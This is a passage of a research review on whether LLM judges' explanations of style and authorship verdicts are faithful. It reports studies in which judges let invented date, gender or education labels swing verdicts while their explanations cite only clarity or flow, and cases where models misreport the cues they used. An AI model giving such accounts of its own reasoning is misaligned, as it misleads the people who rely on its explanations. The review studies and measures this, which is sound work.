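The combined program comes close to LUAR, but much of its accuracy comes from the correction, which is as opaque as any other neural network. For the two pieces of fan fiction, *s* was 0.20 and *r* was 0.82. The features alone would have given the wrong verdict, and the correction reversed it. Zeng and colleagues explain the final verdict by listing the features the two texts share, such as the passives. Those features did raise the score, but a reader who saw only the list would not know that the features together fell short of the threshold.

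Zeng and colleagues measure how much of a verdict the features explain with an "interpretability confidence". For a same-author verdict it is:

(1 + *s*) / (1 + *s* + |*r*|)

For this pair the ratio is 1.20/2.02 = 0.59, which seems too high for a verdict that the correction reversed. Even if the features had shown no similarity (*s* = 0), the same correction would have produced the same verdict with 0.55 confidence. The average of 0.65 for Reddit comments therefore doesn't mean that the features determined 65 percent of the result.

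A deeper problem with dividing the score into two parts is that the network's correction can cancel a feature's effect on *s*. The network learns to predict the right answer, coded as +1 or −1, minus *s*. If extra passives raise *s* by 0.1, the ideal correction falls by 0.1. The real correction is imperfect, so some of the effect probably remains, but the sum doesn't show how much. When Zeng and colleagues replaced Gram2vec with a different set of features, the AUC for the three English collections changed by at most 0.01, which suggests that the program's overall accuracy depends little on which features it starts with. To find out whether passives affected the final verdict, a researcher would have to edit them and run both parts again.

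Zeng and colleagues also state that explanations of language models' predictions can't be faithful. That claim is too strong, because Plunkett and colleagues found that models can learn to report some of their weights fairly well. The advantage of the feature score is that its explanation doesn't need to be tested for faithfulness.

### Self-reports from ordinary models and people

For models not trained to use particular weights, researchers usually have either estimated weights or self-reports, but not both. *Represented but misread* (2026) estimates the weights that models give to a set of cues when they judge the authorship of short chat messages. It fits one regression to the true answers and another to a model's answers, then correlates the two regressions' predictions. The correlation was about −0.5 to −0.6 for most of the chatbot-trained models, so they tended to use the cues in the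 wrong direction.

The analysis includes no self-reports, but judgments like these would be a good test of them. If a model named the cues that actually indicate authorship, it would be misreporting the cues it had used.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* examines models' self-reports about how they write, not how they judge. In it, Contreras gave 25 models a questionnaire about their habits, such as whether they add disclaimers or refuse ambiguous requests, and 151 people rated samples of the models' answers to ordinary requests. Across five traits, the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was only 0.09. For guardedness it was −0.14, although people rated this trait most consistently.

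Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but the 95 percent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12), though word count may not be a fair test because the questionnaire's verbosity scale is largely about disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers. Direct questions and short scenarios about the same tendencies produced unrelated rankings of the models, so a test of stylistic self-reports should use more than one question format.

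These results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, who compared the weights of different attributes within one model, whereas the questionnaire study compares models with one another. A model might accurately report that sentence length affects its judgments more than passives do, but not whether sentence length affects its judgments more than it affects those of other models.

People's self-reports have similar limits. In the study by Chen and colleagues, when people reported a priority one standard deviation higher, the weight of the matching text measure was only 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100 (standard error 0.08). By comparison, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. The increase in weight was 0.93 points when other people's perceptions of each chatbot replaced the text measures.

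People's reasons for individual choices followed the same pattern. Their reasons were closely related to how well they thought the response did on the quality they named (standardised association 0.55), but barely related to the matching text measure (0.01). So if a model's explanation cites clarity but no text measure of clarity predicts its verdicts, the explanation is no worse than people's.

Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length, even when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations. Their ratings of each general quality's importance also helped predict the weight they gave to length, but their relative priorities among those qualities did not detectably improve the prediction. So it makes sense to ask a model how much sentence length affects its ratings, as well as how much it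 values clarity.

Plunkett and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.80 as the highest anyone has found for people's reports of attribute weights. The trained models' reports come close to that, unlike those of the untrained models. The best human baseline for stylistic judgments would be a group of people who rate the same texts as the model and report weights for the same features. A model that matched them would explain itself about as well as a person does, which may still not be good enough for someone appealing against an essay mark.

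### When the features are ground truth

Register features can serve as ground truth for a judge's reasons when the judge is built to calculate its verdicts from them, or when it has been trained to use them and shown to do so in new verdicts.

*JudgeProfile* includes a method that comes close to the first case. A language model only compares two responses on separate attributes, and a formula with fixed weights turns those comparisons into a verdict. With weights fitted to each dataset, average agreement with the reference verdicts rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved. The formula shows exactly how much each attribute counted, but not how the model made the comparisons. Using a tagger's counts instead would make that step transparent too, but the judge could then consider only what a tagger can count. For three of the four models tested both ways, the formula with the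 model's comparisons was less accurate than fully retraining the judge.

Telling a judge which features to use doesn't guarantee that it will weight them as intended. The researchers also gave four models a list of six criteria and let them reach their own verdicts. All four became more accurate, but the estimated weights of one, Qwen3.5-4B, moved further from the target weights. A model that explains its verdict by repeating the criteria in its instructions may therefore be describing those instructions more accurately than its own judgment.

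People don't always follow a marking scheme either. *Autorubric* (2026) uses a regression to estimate how many points each criterion was worth in teaching assistants' marks on four questions. On three questions the criteria explained at least 98.5 percent of the variance in the marks, and the estimates were close to the one or two points in the scheme. On the fourth they explained only 54 percent, partly because the assistants had marked 13 students' answers as a whole, giving them full marks with every criterion recorded as unmet.

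## Tests of faithfulness that do not measure the text

Register features can help explain a verdict only if the verdict depends on the text. An LLM judge also reads the rest of the prompt, such as a note saying who wrote the text, and that note may affect its verdict more than the number of passives in the text does. Most research on faithfulness doesn't measure the text, and some of it can detect influences that a tagger can't.

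### Labels that change the verdict

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The judges had to pick the better text in each pair and briefly explain their choice. After the two texts, the prompt made an invented claim about each, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the claims and asked again. They used two measures:

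- **Verdict shift rate:** how much the verdicts change when the labels are swapped.
- **Cue acknowledgment rate:** the share of explanations that mention the label.

The paper defines the shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but calculates it from totals. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label, and in 42 when it had the 1950 label, so the shift is 30 points. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so at least 30 verdicts changed, and perhaps more. GPT-4o's shift for stories was 16 points. Gemini's shifts were 16 points for answers and 4 for stories, though the 4-point shift could easily be chance. Both judges also preferred texts labeled as written by a human to texts labeled as written by a language model, by up to 22 points.

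None of the explanations mentioned a label. They justified the verdicts by qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

Counting features of the text could not reveal the effect of these labels, because both versions of the prompt contain the same two texts. Counts could still test the reasons the judges gave instead of the labels. Suppose a judge's explanations describe story A's sentences as more varied when A has the newer label, and story B's as more varied when B has it. At least one of these explanations must be false, and a simple program could show which.

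An explanation that omits the label can still be right about other things. The question was why the chosen text was better, and its date is not an obvious answer. In a close contest, both texts may have merits that contributed to the verdict. But an explanation that mentions only those merits omits the label, which decided the outcome.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On average, the labels shifted verdicts by 18 points for factual answers and 23 for stories, but the judges mentioned them in 10 percent of their explanations for answers and 2 percent for stories. The paper's tables imply averages for stories of roughly 20 points and 1 percent. GPT-4o's shifts for the date labels are identical to those in *The Silent Judge*, so the two papers probably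 share those results.

These are the results for stories with two of the labels:

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Mentions of the date | Shift towards "educated" | Mentions of education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

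A faithful judge would need to mention the label only when the label decided its verdict. If education decided 74 of Qwen3's 100 verdicts, about 74 percent of its explanations should mention education, but only 13 percent did. For GPT-4o the expected rate is 8 percent and the actual rate was 1.5 percent, a much smaller gap. No judge mentioned the author's age when choosing between stories, although that label shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts by 29 points.

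Qwen3 showed the opposite mismatch. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its explanations for factual answers, but swapping those labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. It may have cited a label that made no difference, or the label may have changed many verdicts in opposite directions that mostly cancelled out. The two rates don't distinguish these possibilities, because they don't show whether the mentions occur in the pairs whose verdicts flipped.

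The judges mentioned labels less often for stories than for factual answers, which is a bad sign for explanations of style. It may be easier to justify a preference between two stories by their "voice" or "flow" than to invent a factual difference between two answers. But the study includes only one collection of stories and one of factual answers, so the gap in how often the judges mentioned labels could have other causes.

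### When the explanation changes but the verdict doesn't

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turned the idea behind these experiments into a causal definition. Let *X* be the texts, *C* a cue that should be irrelevant, *r* the verdict and *e* the explanation. A judge is "cue-invariant" if changing *C* while *X* stays fixed affects neither the verdict nor the explanation:

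Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*)

E[φ(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[φ(*e*) | *X*]

E is an average, and φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches the label. If the first equation fails, the cue has influenced the verdict, which the paper calls outcome anchoring. If the second fails, the cue has influenced the explanation, which the paper calls rationale anchoring. The cue could influence a judge's explanations without influencing its verdicts.

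Five small open models compared pairs of summaries under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** correct labels saying whether a language model or an older program wrote each summary.
- **Flip:** the same labels the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** an official-looking badge that carries no information.
- **Reveal-After:** wrong labels first, then the correct ones.

In most of the experiments the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so the judges had no good reason to prefer either one. When the researchers revealed the correct labels, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases. Some of these changes may be a reaction to being corrected, since chat models often reconsider when a user gives them new information.

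The explanations also changed when the verdicts didn't. The paper reports an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). That seems too large, because 0.75 on this scale corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be very strange for two explanations of the same choice. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. Either way, two explanations can be worded differently and still give the same reasons. Only two of the five judges, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, often adapted their explanations to match the labels.

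Tapwal and colleagues also tried having the judge first write notes on each summary, with supporting quotations. The judge couldn't edit these notes and had to base its scores and verdict on them. This reduced the share of verdicts that changed after the reveal to between 5 and 22 percent. Some of the improvement probably comes from ties, because a judge that sees a tie has less reason to switch sides. Without labels, judges that followed this procedure called equivalent summaries a tie 82 to 94 percent of the time, while judges that gave a direct verdict almost never did. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding was much less effective, and made them easier to sway with padding or a confident tone.

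Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. Even if no label affected a judge's ratings, its explanations could still misstate how much sentence length affects them.

### Does the explanation mention what mattered?

A researcher has to look at individual cases to find out whether explanations mention a cue when it matters. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested this by inserting words into texts. In one example, a text describes an older man sweeping the ground while somebody enters a building, and the model has to decide whether this means the man is outdoors. At first the model was almost certain that the text didn't settle the question. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it became 94 percent confident that the man was outdoors. Its explanation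 mentioned the sweeping but not the word "greyish", so by this test it was unfaithful.

An older version of the test only checked whether explanations mention the words that change the answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input every time. The Correlational Counterfactual Test prevents this:

faithfulness = correlation between *E* and *I*

For each insertion, *E* is 1 if the explanation mentions the new word and 0 if it doesn't, and *I* is how far the insertion shifts the model's probabilities. A model that mentions every inserted word gets no credit, because its mentions don't show which words mattered.

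Siegel and colleagues also show that the correlation depends on how often insertions change the model's answer. Suppose a model's explanations mention 60 percent of the inserted words that change its answer and 20 percent of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation between mentions and changes is 0.41. If only 1.4 percent do, as happened with one model on a common-sense test, the correlation falls to 0.12, even though the explanations are just as informative. Edits to register features would have the same problem: if removing passives rarely changes a verdict, a low correlation wouldn't necessarily mean the explanations are poor.

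For their alternative measure, Siegel and colleagues ask the model for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each length, they compare the share of influential words that the explanations mention with the share of uninfluential ones, then combine the results into a score from 0.5 (no information) to 1. They tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions in each of three datasets. Larger and more capable models were more faithful by every measure.

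The three datasets cover common sense and simple inference, where a good model's actual reason will often be the one that sounds sensible. Siegel and colleagues warn that results on such tasks could overstate how faithful a model's explanations are when people would disapprove of the real reason. An example would be a model marking essays that rewards a formal tone against its instructions.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for influences that explanations omit. A language model suggests concepts that might influence decisions, and the software varies them in the input and keeps those that change the tested model's decisions but seldom appear in its reasoning. Siegel and colleagues describe work of this kind on hiring, loans and university admissions, in which one of the unmentioned influences was the formality of the writing. Unlike a false date, formality is part of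 the text's language, so a tagger could measure which register features differed between the formal and informal versions. Further edits could show which of those features changed the decisions.

### Predicting the model's next answer

All of these tests look for a particular influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne and colleagues, looks at whether the explanation is useful. A model answers a question and explains its answer. An observer, in this case also a language model, then predicts how the first model will answer a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is:

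NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the observer predicts correctly on 80 of 100 related questions without the explanations and 86 with them. The explanations corrected 6 of the 20 errors, so NSG = 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. If the observer had improved from 50 to 56, the NSG would be 0.06/0.50 = 0.12, because there were 50 errors to correct instead of 20. A negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse.

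Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. Each related question described another case from the same data that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Five models served as observers, and at least three were also among the 18.

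Explanations made every model easier to predict, with an NSG between 11.0 and 36.5 percent. They helped most with predictions about diabetes (42.8 percent) and least with moral dilemmas (6.0 percent). Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that gives inconsistent answers can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8 percent, compared with the actual score of 35.6 percent.

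To find out whether models know something special about themselves, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This is similar to Nisbett and Wilson's control, in which other people guess a person's reasons. The models' own explanations were better, but not by much:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
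|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Another model's explanation therefore provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Most of the benefit seems to come from general knowledge about how a sensible model would decide, and at most a small part from self-knowledge.

Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, even though its explanation had not mentioned gender.

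### How both results can be right

The cue studies make explanations look nearly worthless and the prediction study makes them look fairly useful, but these results are compatible because an explanation can omit an important influence and still describe the others well. Suppose a date label decides 20 of every 100 verdicts and no explanation mentions it. If an observer has to predict verdicts on other texts with the same labels, the omission doesn't make the predictions worse, and the observer may learn a good deal from the explanations about how the judge responds to everything else. The omission shows up only if the labels vary in the related cases, so a prediction test can miss a hidden influence that the researchers haven't varied.

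The tasks were also very different. A patient's record in the prediction study contains a handful of named facts, and the important ones are fairly obvious. A judge comparing stories can respond to thousands of properties, but its explanation can mention only a few. An NSG of 30 percent for heart disease therefore may not carry over to judgments of literary quality.

Another possible difference is the age of the models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that cue tests are becoming uninformative because the newest models resist such biases, and most of the judges in the cue studies are old. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that, averaged over twelve tests of bias, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. The 2026 judges include fairly small models such as Qwen3.8-27B and Haiku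 5.5, so the strongest models may do better, but it is too early to assume that new models no longer have these biases.

A stylistic reason can also improve predictions merely because the feature it cites tends to occur with the one that affects the model's judgment. The related texts would have to include some where only one of the two features appears, and a tagger would be the obvious way to choose them.

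### What models' answers about grammar reveal

The small advantage of a model's own explanations suggests some self-knowledge, but other research on language casts doubt on this. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every sentence. This gives a direct measure of which of two sentences the model is more likely to produce:

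direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

One test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences with its answers to questions such as which of the two is better English. If the model's answers depend on its own tendencies, they should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well, whether measured by their answers or by their probabilities. But on the pairs where models or methods disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. A simpler experiment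 on predicting the next word gave the same result.

The comparison with nearly identical models is stricter than the one in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which used explanations from models in other families. Models from different families differ in many ways, so a model's own explanation might fit its behaviour better because both reflect the same training. It would be informative to repeat the prediction test with explanations from a nearly identical model. If these helped just as much, the advantage of a model's own explanations wouldn't be evidence of introspection.

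Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, points out that Song and colleagues base their conclusion on a failure to find an effect, as they acknowledge. Pasternak tested 17 newer models on where the emphasis belongs in a sentence. For example, after "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, but capitalizing BOOK instead is odd. Sentence probabilities worked better for small models, but some larger ones did better when they had to choose between the two sentences. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3 percent accuracy this way, well above its result from probabilities.

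Pasternak suggests that asking a model about sentences tests something like comprehension, while measuring its probabilities tests something like production. A model that rarely writes words in capitals might give low probabilities to two sentences that contain them, yet still recognise which one is right. Answers that don't match the probabilities could therefore reflect a different kind of linguistic knowledge.

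This matters for explanations of style because judging a text is closer to comprehension. A model can rate the committee minutes as formal without estimating how likely it would be to write them, so Song and colleagues' result doesn't show that the model's explanation is unfaithful. But Pasternak tested whether the models' answers were correct, not whether the models could identify how they had reached them, so the study provides no evidence of introspection either. A closer test would compare a model's stated reasons for its formality ratings with the weights estimated for that model and for a nearly identical one.

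### Looking for register inside the model

Researchers can also look for register in the network itself. In an early attempt, *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to identify the register of web pages, repeating the training 100 times on different random splits of 38,760 texts. They then used Integrated Gradients, a method that gradually moves the input from a blank baseline to the real text and adds up how much each word contributes to the classifier's score. They kept the words that were important in most of the runs.

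The most important words for classifying how-to pages included *how*, *recipe* and *tips*; for discussions, *question*, *faq* and *forum*; and for narratives, which include news and sports reports, *newswire*, *ufc* and *bundesliga*. Many of these words indicate a topic or a type of website rather than a grammatical habit. A program can evidently learn to recognise registers without relying mainly on the features that linguists use to describe them. If it explained a verdict by the rate of past-tense verbs, the explanation might be true of the text and typical of the register, but the verdict might have depended on a word such as *bundesliga* instead.

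Attribution methods score individual words, so a high score for *was* in *was approved* wouldn't show whether the classifier responded to the passive, the past tense or the word itself.

Newer work uses sparse autoencoders to look for more abstract properties. Each number in a model's activations usually helps represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations for a word as a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero, and to reconstruct the original activations from that list. Because only a few entries are active at once, each is more likely to correspond to something recognisable. Researchers usually call the entries "features", but "units" avoids confusion with register features.

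Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, applied this method to Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, using autoencoders with 131,072 units. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences containing words that have both a literal and a slang meaning. *Fire* can refer to flames or to an excellent film. For each unit they calculated:

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

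Since the word is the same in both cases, the word alone can't explain a high value. The researchers listed the 100 units with the highest values in each language. In one of the model's deeper layers, ten units appeared on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was less than one unit and the largest was seven.

The signal for slang was spread over many units, most of them specific to one or two of the languages. One unit had a precision of 97 percent but was active for only 24 percent of the slang.

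To test whether the shared units affect the model's output, Kialy and colleagues averaged their directions into a vector *v* and added it to the model's activations *h* as it wrote:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Positive values of α made the writing less formal. The correlation between α and formality ranged from −0.33 to −0.51 across nine languages. The researchers hadn't used six of these languages to find the units, and in those six the average formality score fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Random units didn't have this effect.

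The formality scores came from GPT-4o-mini and correlated at only 0.62 with human ratings. Adding register counts could show whether the steered texts merely contain more slang or also have more contractions, more second-person pronouns and fewer nominalisations. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that slang and literal uses of a word differ in meaning and emotion as well as register, so the units may represent something broader than informality. Register counts would also help with this uncertainty.

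The experiment shows that the units can influence what the model writes, but it doesn't test how the model judges a text or explains its judgment. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) looks for the internal basis of judges' biases, such as those connected with long answers and appeals to authority. To connect an internal representation of register with a stated reason, a researcher would have to link the text, the verdict and the explanation:

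1. Find the units that respond to a register feature, such as passives. Check them against tagger counts in texts that vary in passives but not in topic or sentence length.
2. Suppress those units while the model reads a text and rates its formality. If passives matter, the rating should fall by more than it does after equally large changes to unrelated units.
3. Repeat this for many texts. If the explanations are faithful, ratings should fall more for texts whose explanations cite passives than for similar texts whose explanations don't.
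4. Activate the units while the model reads a text without passives, and see whether both the rating and the explanation change.

The last step matters because, as Tang and colleagues found, a model can learn to report an internal signal correctly without relying on the signal itself. If activating the units raises the formality rating and the model cites passives that aren't in the text, the explanation fails the textual check but is probably faithful. If the rating rises and the explanation still cites only the vocabulary, it omits the influence the researchers introduced.
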